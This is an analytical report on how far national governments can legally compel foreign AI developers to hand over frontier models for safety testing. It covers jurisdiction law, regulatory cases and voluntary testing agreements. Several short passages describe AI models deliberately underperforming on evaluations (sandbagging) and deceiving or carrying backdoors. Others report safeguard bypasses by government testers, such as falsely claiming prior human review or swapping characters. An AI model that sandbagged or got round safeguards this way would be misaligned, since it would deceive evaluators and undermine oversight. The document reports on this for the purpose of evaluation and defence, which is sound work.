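# Jurisdictional limits on national governments testing foreign-developed AI models

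## Why governments test AI models built abroad, and what they need from the developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and people almost everywhere use them. When a government elsewhere wants to find out what one of these models can do, the developer and usually the computers that run the model are outside its territory, so its access depends largely on people over whom it has no authority.

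An AI model built in one country can cause harm in others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer determines whether a model can produce it, through the training data and safety training, and the imagery can then appear wherever the model is available. The paper uses the term "AI middle-powers" for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence as markets or rule-makers. These include France and Canada, where Mistral AI and Cohere respectively build general-purpose models. Outside estimates suggest that neither company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the study's threshold for the frontier.

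Test results have justified the worry. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Star, describes British government testers bypassing the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtaining hacking tips. A large number of automated prompts got another system, which the newspaper agreed not to name, to provide a recipe for anthrax. Companies run such tests too, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

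Even if a government regulates only deployment, the ministry deciding where to allow a model needs to know what the model can do, and one application will not show it the full range. Anton Leicht, a critic whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, doubts that testing is a good use of a middle power's effort. He argues that these countries cannot constrain frontier development and should govern how people deploy the models instead. His argument has some merit, and most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues found do apply to deployment.

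### Closed models, open models and the bodies that test them

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and others use the model remotely. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Application programming interface (API) access means sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs over the internet, without receiving its weights. Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases the model.

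Getting the developer's consent is mainly a problem with closed-weight models, which include the most capable ones. In cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. At least in this field, a government that tested only models it could download would encounter new capabilities only months after they appeared in closed models.

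The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known government tester. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by its own account, has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has no regulatory power and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Still, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The Star reported. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

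The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has voluntary agreements with frontier developers and was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that CAISI's mandate shifted towards national security in 2025 and now includes searching for backdoors in adversaries' systems. The United States is therefore also a testing state (a country whose government wants to test a model) when the model is Chinese. Unlike CAISI, the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, has legal powers to evaluate models and act on the results.

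Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to AISI. Some of them work together in a ten-member network founded in November 2024, which includes the United States, the EU and Kenya but not China. The network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) under its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which reflects a narrower interest in how to measure well.

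### What each kind of access lets a tester find

A model may score low on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, because the tester prompted it poorly, or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers try to tell these apart through elicitation, the effort to draw out what a trained model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testing without it can lead to serious misjudgments of a model. Most of the access that testers ask for is meant to improve elicitation.

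Anyone with an account can use the public API to test what an ordinary user could get from a model and how easily its safeguards give way, but only after release and on the developer's terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the released product's guardrails hide the model's full capabilities, and that limits on the number of queries may leave too few answers for a statistically sound result.

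**API access before release** allows the same queries as access after release, but testers get the answers while the developer can still change its plans. The developer alone decides who gets access and for how long. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations; AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mainly find the obvious problems. With a longer window, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version rather different from the one they tested.

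Government testers need a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" model lacks the training to refuse. By testing that version with the filters off, governments can measure the model's underlying ability, which is what matters if somebody later finds a way around the safeguards. Only the developer can supply this version of a closed-weight model, and it has reason to be careful because a dishonest tester could use it to help mount a cyberattack.

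**Visible reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The raw text can show that a model recognised a dangerous request and declined it, when the answer alone would look like failure. It can also expose reasoning that is itself dangerous. The developer chooses whether testers see the raw text or a summary. Work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, on OpenAI's o3 model shows how much a tester can miss. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's admission that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

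Some developers have also let outsiders see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word or word-fragment. Testers can use these to calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly, instead of running the model until the answer appears. If a model gives that answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who can only sample needs about 10,000 runs to expect to see it once. But the probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design, such as its internal dimensions, which developers regard as trade secrets. Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own data, can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompting leaves hidden.

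**Internal documents** cover what went into the training data, how the safeguards work and what the company's own tests found. Testers can use them to check the company's claims and to examine what the company did not test. Governments' access to this information is uneven. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its collaborations bring privileged access to companies' development approaches, while The Star reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. Both may be true, since OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI details of their safeguards, including known weaknesses, but Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more than basic information about training data.

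Testers need the developer's staff to explain odd results and fix broken connections. Brundage and colleagues also want interviews and records of how the company made its safety decisions, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Engineers have little time to spare around a launch, and the company decides how they spend it.

A tester with full access to a model's weights can read and alter its internal activity as it runs, and can look for signs of deception or for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a certain input sets off). Such methods have found harmful behaviour in open-weight models that questioning alone missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed model as of January 2026. Evaluators are pressing for this access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art*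 (2026) treats question-and-answer tests as a first look that is no longer enough when the concern is a model that deceives. The developer can give full access without handing over a copy of the weights, by letting the tester work on its premises or use tools that run on its servers.

Developers have serious reasons to limit outside testers' access to their models. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven security risks in outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the testing ends. State-backed thieves might well find it easier to steal from a small testing organisation than from the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims and add expertise, but describes them as something its members do "where appropriate". In practice,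 a bespoke contract settles most of the terms of testing, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication.

The only items on this list that a government can count on without asking the developer are the public API, on the company's terms, and any model weights the developer has published.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

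Governments have mostly not legislated for the rest. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the statutes, regulations, guidance, strategies and pending bills of nineteen middle powers and the European Union, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They read the primary texts and recorded each relevant provision under one or more of four headings: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction.

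The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions, Brazil has 18, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. The United Kingdom has twelve, all in statutes on online safety and on crime and policing, and none of them imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

The study's sample contains 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, and 90 of them provide for self-assessment. Six are binding. Four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and two of those four, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI, apply to the model's developer. The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings count the Korean article as doing so. A developer in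 California or Hangzhou therefore faces at most two such duties across the sample.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body with a mandate to evaluate models. Only the EU's body, the AI Office, has enforcement powers. In the other ten, including AISI's home jurisdiction, a testing institute that finds something alarming can tell the company, inform ministers or publish its findings.

These counts depend partly on document length, because the researchers made one record for each section of a document. A long guideline can therefore count for more than a short, forceful statute. The researchers also coded what the texts require without observing what anyone does, and practice can differ from the text. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though the sample contains no binding provisions from Japan. The sample was also chosen deliberately,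 so it does not represent the world.

The mapping's most important gap for foreign testing is probably that it excludes voluntary commitments by companies and anything in defence or national security. Yet AISI gets the models it tests by agreement with the companies, and works with Britain's security agencies on what it learns. The mapping therefore shows how little governments can demand, but provides almost no evidence of how much they obtain in practice.

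A legislature could require foreign developers to submit their models for testing, but its officials could not enforce that law abroad, because a state's power to coerce usually ends at its own borders. Even a willing company may not be free to help, because its home government can restrict what it shares with foreigners, as the United States did with an export order in June 2026. The tester's own law may also forbid it to send certain test materials, such as questions about pathogens or unpatched software, or files that contain personal data, to a server abroad.

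## What international law lets a state demand of a company in another country

International lawyers divide a state's authority over people and companies into three kinds of jurisdiction, because different limits apply to each. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to somebody, usually through a court or tribunal. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to make people comply, such as by searching an office, seizing property or making an arrest. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines all three in its 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) reviews that restatement.

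### The Lotus case

The leading judgment on these limits arose from a collision on the high seas between the French mail steamer Lotus and the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on 2 August 1926. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

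France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court sided with Turkey in 1927. It held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty permits it. On its own territory, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" under international law to make laws and hold trials about events abroad.

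*Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records that the judges in the *Lotus* case split six to six and that the President's casting vote decided it. Moore objected only to one article of the Turkish penal code, so the even split somewhat overstates the disagreement. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* went much further and held that no state's law could bind anyone outside its territory. The court rejected that view, and states now routinely regulate conduct abroad, though they are still barred from using their power in another state's territory.

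Turkey could punish Demons because he had come ashore there. The disputed article of its penal code applied to foreigners who committed offences abroad only if the police arrested them in Turkey. If the Lotus had sailed straight home, Turkey could not have used the article against him.

### What gives a state the right to make a rule

Today a state needs some link with whatever it regulates. The American Law Institute's phrase in 2018 was a "genuine connection". Its earlier *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) lists the usual grounds:

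- Territory: conduct, people and property inside the country.
- Nationality: what the state's own nationals do, at home or abroad.
- Effects: conduct abroad that has, or aims to have, a substantial effect inside the country.
- Protection of the state: certain conduct by foreigners abroad that they direct against its security or a few similar interests.

The effects ground, or effects doctrine, matters most for AI. Lawyers know it mainly from competition law, where price-fixing in one country can hurt buyers in another. Ryngaert describes a 1993 case in which the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to reinsurers in the United Kingdom, even though British rules already covered them.

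The law is less clear on how weak the link may be. Ryngaert asks whether clearing a foreign deal's dollars through a US bank account is enough of a link to the United States, and suggests that some territorial links are too weak to count. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state with a sufficient link must still act reasonably. Under the 1987 text it had to, and it was supposed to defer to another state whose interest was clearly greater. The 2018 text treats reasonableness only as a guide for American courts interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few courts have followed the 1987 rule to make it binding custom, though he would derive a softer version from principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. On either view of the present law, a testing state probably does not have to prove that its interest outweighs America's before it legislates.

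### One order, step by step

Suppose a mid-sized state passes a law requiring every developer of a frontier model to hand over new models for testing before release. It then orders a Californian company with no office, servers or customers in the country to deliver one.

1. **Making the rule.** Parliament can pass the law, and the state's own courts will apply it. Whether other governments must accept that it binds the company is doubtful, because the work takes place in California and the company is American. Only the effects ground is left.

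2. **Serving the order.** An official can email it. Some governments, though, regard the direct delivery of compulsory papers on their soil as an exercise of foreign power, and the main treaty on serving documents abroad covers only civil and commercial matters. Going through diplomatic channels avoids the quarrel but gives the home government a chance to delay.

3. **Getting a judgment.** A local court can hear the case without the company and rule against it. The American Law Institute's 2018 text recognises almost no limit in international custom on a court's authority to do this, apart from the immunity of states and similar bodies. Ryngaert thinks that custom may well require a genuine connection here too. A foreign court may disregard the judgment, but it is still good at home.

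4. **Collecting a fine.** The company has nothing in the country to take, so the state would have to ask a court in California. California's statute on foreign judgments covers awards of money and expressly leaves out fines and other penalties.

5. **Taking the model.** Officials who walked into a Californian server hall would break the Lotus rule as well as Californian law. Copying the weights by hacking from abroad would raise much the same objection. A treaty on legal assistance might let the state request evidence for a criminal case, but American authorities would decide whether to help.

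A state has more power over a foreign developer that has a subsidiary in its territory. Officials can serve legal papers at the subsidiary's office. Local courts clearly have authority over the subsidiary and can seize its bank balance or the parent company's shares in it. The EU also requires some foreign developers to appoint a local representative, which mainly helps with serving papers and correspondence. A subsidiary is less useful for getting the model itself, because a sales office does not normally hold unreleased weights and its staff may be unable to get them. The state can order the subsidiary to obtain the model from its parent and fine it for failing, but the parent may prefer to pay the fine or close the office.

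Police can in principle seize a server in a local data centre with a warrant, because it is property inside the country. A cloud company often owns the building and the machines, and the state can give orders to that company too. But developers use data centres abroad largely to run models they have already released. An unreleased model may never be stored there, and if it is, encryption could prevent the police from reading it.

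A state has a much stronger claim to make rules for a foreign company that has paying customers in the country, because the company is doing business on its territory. If the state fines the company, a court may be able to order those customers to pay the state what they owe the company. The government can also threaten to keep the service out of the country, which it can do without acting abroad. None of these measures gives testers access to the model. The customers are paying for a product already on sale, so they connect the state with the company more than with the model it wants to test.

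### A model that nobody has used yet

Testing is most useful before release, which is also when the state's legal claim is weakest. Territory and nationality both give jurisdiction to the United States. The security ground covers conduct directed against the state, and a company training a general-purpose model for sale is not directing it against anyone. The effects ground is hard to use because a model that no outsider has used has had no effect abroad. It is harder to use under the American Law Institute's 2018 rule, which dropped the 1987 rule's coverage of conduct intended to have a substantial effect. H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a page in an open casebook, reprints the 2018 rule, which covers "conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory".

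The testing state can answer that the effects are foreseeable. Developers usually release a model in many countries at once, and testing is meant to find dangers before anyone is harmed. In judging whether a rule is reasonable, the 1987 text counts a "substantial, direct, and foreseeable effect" in favour of jurisdiction. Merger law offers a stronger precedent. In *Gencor* (1999), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the European Commission's veto of a merger between two platinum businesses in South Africa. The judges accepted that the Commission could act before platinum prices rose, because the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. The Lotus judgment also helps a little, because the Court observed that the law punishes manslaughter more for its effects than for the offender's intent.

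This is a good argument, but it works better for platinum than for an AI model. The platinum businesses already had a market in Europe for a familiar product. A developer may keep its new model out of the testing state, or withhold it from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Harm could still cross the border, for example if someone stole the weights and used them in a cyberattack, but the effect would be less direct because it would depend on another person's crime. That harm is also only a possibility, whereas in the Lotus case eight people had already died.

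Many governments would probably still find the link sufficient, at least for a developer that plans to sell in their country. Ryngaert notes that the "genuine connection" test leaves room for new grounds for jurisdiction as state practice develops. A state that ordered tests because of this link might therefore help establish it as a legal ground, but the state would still have no way to obtain the model.

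### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has run into this problem with 4chan, an American internet forum. The Online Safety Act places duties on websites available to people in the United Kingdom, wherever the company is. 4chan said in a court filing that it has no presence or equipment outside the United States. According to the parts of the American judge's opinion reproduced in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), Ofcom based its case for jurisdiction on information 4chan had published: the forum had more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7 percent of its users were in Britain, and it used that share to sell advertising. A state seeking to test an unreleased foreign model would have a much weaker link to it.

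In April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan a notice demanding its written assessment of the risk from illegal content. Ofcom also asked for the company's worldwide revenue. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom serve notices by email, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, but 4chan complained that it had not been properly served. It also objected that the demand violated its rights under the US Constitution, including free speech and the protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. 4chan did not supply the information, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 and added daily penalties, which Ofcom confirms reached their maximum of £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it a further £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages.

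In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, asked a federal judge in Washington to declare, in effect, that the UK's Online Safety Act was unenforceable against them (Covington, 2025). Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026, writing that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, explains that American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from civil suits, and that the exception for commercial activity did not apply because Ofcom was acting as a regulator. A ministry demanding a model for testing could expect the same protection under current law.

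A company may have more success using American law as a defense against a foreign fine. Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but he remarked that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He added that they need not enforce foreign penalties even when no constitutional right is at stake. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), by 4chan's lawyer, Byrne, quotes these passages. The remark about penalties matters more for AI testing than the one about the Constitution, because a developer fined for withholding a model could rely on it without persuading a judge that model weights are speech.

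Ofcom has since renewed its demand for the £520,000. Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as Scottish Legal News reported in *And finally… spin your wheels*. On 20 October 2026 Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that four of the sites that had not paid had blocked visitors from Britain and three were carrying on as before.

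Orders sent abroad can have an effect. Byrne writes that Ofcom has targeted about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. He is a campaigner, and a platform that did not refuse may not have complied in full, but his count does not suggest general defiance. Companies with a large British business also behave differently from the four that refused. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content in court, and lost because they could not show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

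A site that blocks British visitors also gives Ofcom part of what it wants. The law firm RPC notes in *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act aims to protect people in the United Kingdom and does not require platforms to limit what users elsewhere see. The same response would give a testing institute almost nothing. If a developer kept its model out of the country, the testers would learn nothing about it, and people elsewhere could still use it to attack the country's hospitals or banks.

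### DeepSeek and the Italian regulator

On 28 January 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected, whether they stored it in China and what they had used to train the model. According to the Garante, the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

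The Garante had the stronger legal case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, even for free, and Italians had been downloading and using the chatbot. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores around the time of the request, which supports the claim that DeepSeek was not operating in Italy from then on, but does not help its case on data it had already collected.

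But the order could not force anyone in Hangzhou to answer the questions. Other regulators turned to companies within their reach. In June 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app as unlawful content to Apple and Google, which both have substantial business to lose in Germany, and asked them to consider removing it from their German stores.

Italy's competition authority later had more success with the same Chinese companies. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot could make things up. In January 2026 it announced that it had closed the case after the companies agreed to improve the warnings. So a developer that had denied being subject to European law was willing to bargain with an Italian regulator within a year. A clearer warning is a small concession, however, and the case is weak evidence that DeepSeek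 would have handed over an unreleased model.

### Laws that forbid a company to obey

Some home governments have blocking laws, which make it illegal for a company to comply with a foreign order. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In serious cases a company faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan and may lose its licence to operate. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which is broad enough to include a model's weights and the developer's test results. If the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had insisted on internal records held in Hangzhou, DeepSeek might have needed the Chinese government's permission to hand them over.

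France's blocking law, passed in 1968 and widened in 1980, forbids anyone to request or hand over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, except through treaty channels. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000 for an individual, or a fine of up to €90,000 for a company. If a foreign regulator ordered Mistral AI to produce technical documents for an investigation, the company could therefore be committing a crime in France by complying. French prosecutors have seldom used the law, though in 2007 France's highest criminal court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information for litigation in the United States.

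Foreign courts do not always accept a blocking law as an excuse. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about a French aircraft maker, that the French statute did not prevent an American court from ordering a company before it to produce evidence. A company in that position has to choose which country's law to break and will naturally consider which country can penalize it more, so a mid-sized testing state would often lose to the United States or China.

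Both laws apply more clearly to compulsion than to cooperation. The French statute concerns evidence for proceedings, and Article 36 concerns courts and law enforcement, so a research institute that asks to test a model and cannot punish a refusal may fall outside both. A government that gives its testers coercive powers may therefore trigger a blocking law that would not have applied to a voluntary request. Even without such powers, the institute may still be subject to other rules on exports and data.

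Members of the US Congress have instead proposed letting Americans sue foreign regulators over censorship orders. The GRANITE Act, which was before both houses in October 2026, and the HOMEFRONT Act, a House bill, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in Washington. Byrne is campaigning for the GRANITE Act. Contreras had noted that Congress could change the immunity rule. A developer's lawyers would have good reason to argue that an order to submit a model for testing is censorship, though it is not obviously so.

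## Testing by agreement with the company, and the US demand to test first

Governments often cannot compel foreign developers to provide unreleased models, and have obtained almost every one they have tested by asking. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments would help to test new models before release, but the developers were slow to act on the agreement. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute, AISI, anything close to early access. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that later became CAISI. Early access then became routine for AISI until September 2026, when news broke that the White House had asked two developers to let American testers go first.

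### What a company agrees to

OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the two older agreements were "ongoing" and now took the form of updated memoranda of understanding. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, a company can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no legal authority to delay or block a release. The original agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), not for any public account of the tests.

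Britain relies on similar arrangements. Its 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding, and they cover much more than testing. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Anthropic memorandum concerned "AI opportunities" that could help the economy grow. A developer that lets AISI test its models may therefore also hope to do business with British ministries.

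Companies can give government testers extensive access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports Anthropic's September 2025 statement that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, in configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information. Anthropic said the researchers also worked with early safeguards and data from its safety filters while looking for ways around these protections.

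In return, the company gets skilled people to attack its product before criminals do. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI's testers got past Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. The article also quotes a security executive, Ronald Lewis, as saying that taking part makes a company look responsible and increases demand for security products. The agreements may also help companies to head off legislation. Several draft bills in Congress would give CAISI permanent legal authority and make evaluation compulsory, and a company that already cooperates can argue that the bills are unnecessary.

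If a company stops cooperating, the government has no legal remedy, but it can complain publicly or threaten to legislate. The American government can also withhold contracts, and in March 2026 the Pentagon went further by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Britain has much less leverage over American companies.

### What governments have received

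AISI says it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that the developer never released, and developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards. The figures are not comparable because one counts models and the other counts evaluations. Neither shows how long the testers had or what they could see. AISI has published more about its results. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing and found that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*.

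AISI was the only foreign government body to test Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic otherwise shared in April 2026 with a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In AISI's test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

So the institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia did not receive the model for safety testing at that point. Anthropic did sign a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025, mainly on evaluation methods, and one with the Australian government in 2026 that provides for joint safety evaluations. Such a memorandum gives an institute a contact and a reason to ask for a model, but it does not seem to have given either country early access to the one that worried governments most.

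The European Union had to negotiate for longer. By May 2026 it was demanding access to Mythos for cyber defence, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, a later model in the series, only in September. By then Anthropic had already launched the successor, Mythos 5.1, and Bloomberg reported that ENISA did not have it. These details come from The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA's agreement is still useful to European defenders, since attackers may later get models of that strength, but it came too late to influence Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.

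### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a second way for the American government to see new models early, alongside CAISI's agreements, and put different agencies in charge. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to design the scheme within 60 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, was only to be consulted.

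The order applies to any "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures how good a model is at hacking. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer then choose together which partners get the model early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, calls the framework voluntary and says the section may not be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

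The order does not define "trusted partners", the term that matters most to a foreign tester. Their early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as its example. The relevant section of the order does not mention foreign governments. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, it has to wait for the American preview to end, and the American government has a say in whether it gets the model at all. Otherwise, the order does not specify when a developer may share a model with AISI.

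The threshold measures only cyber capability, so a model that was unusually helpful with pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not be covered. Outsiders cannot check whether it would be, because the threshold is secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the arrangement a "preview before the preview" and objects mainly to this secrecy. It argues that the EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law.

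Even a voluntary 30-day period for American agencies could leave too little time for foreign testing. If the agencies used the whole period and AISI then took the 20 business days mentioned in the EU's code of practice, the developer would have to hold a finished model for about 58 days. Anthropic launched two new models three weeks apart in September 2026. A company working at that speed would be strongly tempted to shorten or drop the British tests. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days, which could have made the delay even longer.

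There is reason to doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used an export order to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers that saw these events would probably not feel free to ignore a White House request.

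On 4 August officials met technology companies to settle the review process. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that the process would cover only closed models and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. The British therefore had no published rule to check the American policy on new models against when American officials invoked it that autumn.

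### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, was available only to approved users. AISI had neither version before launch. Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, AISI could test it like any other customer, but it had no access to Mythos 5.1, which would have shown what the model could do without the extra safeguards.

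The Financial Times first reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which covered the story on 9 September, reported that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. According to the Financial Times, comparable American organisations did get access, and British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company. A spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

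Anthropic still used outside testers. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models credits METR with testing their ability to automate AI research. Three private firms tried to defeat Fable 5.1's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. AISI does some of the same work, but a contractor reports to its client and has no duty to warn the British government.

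On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

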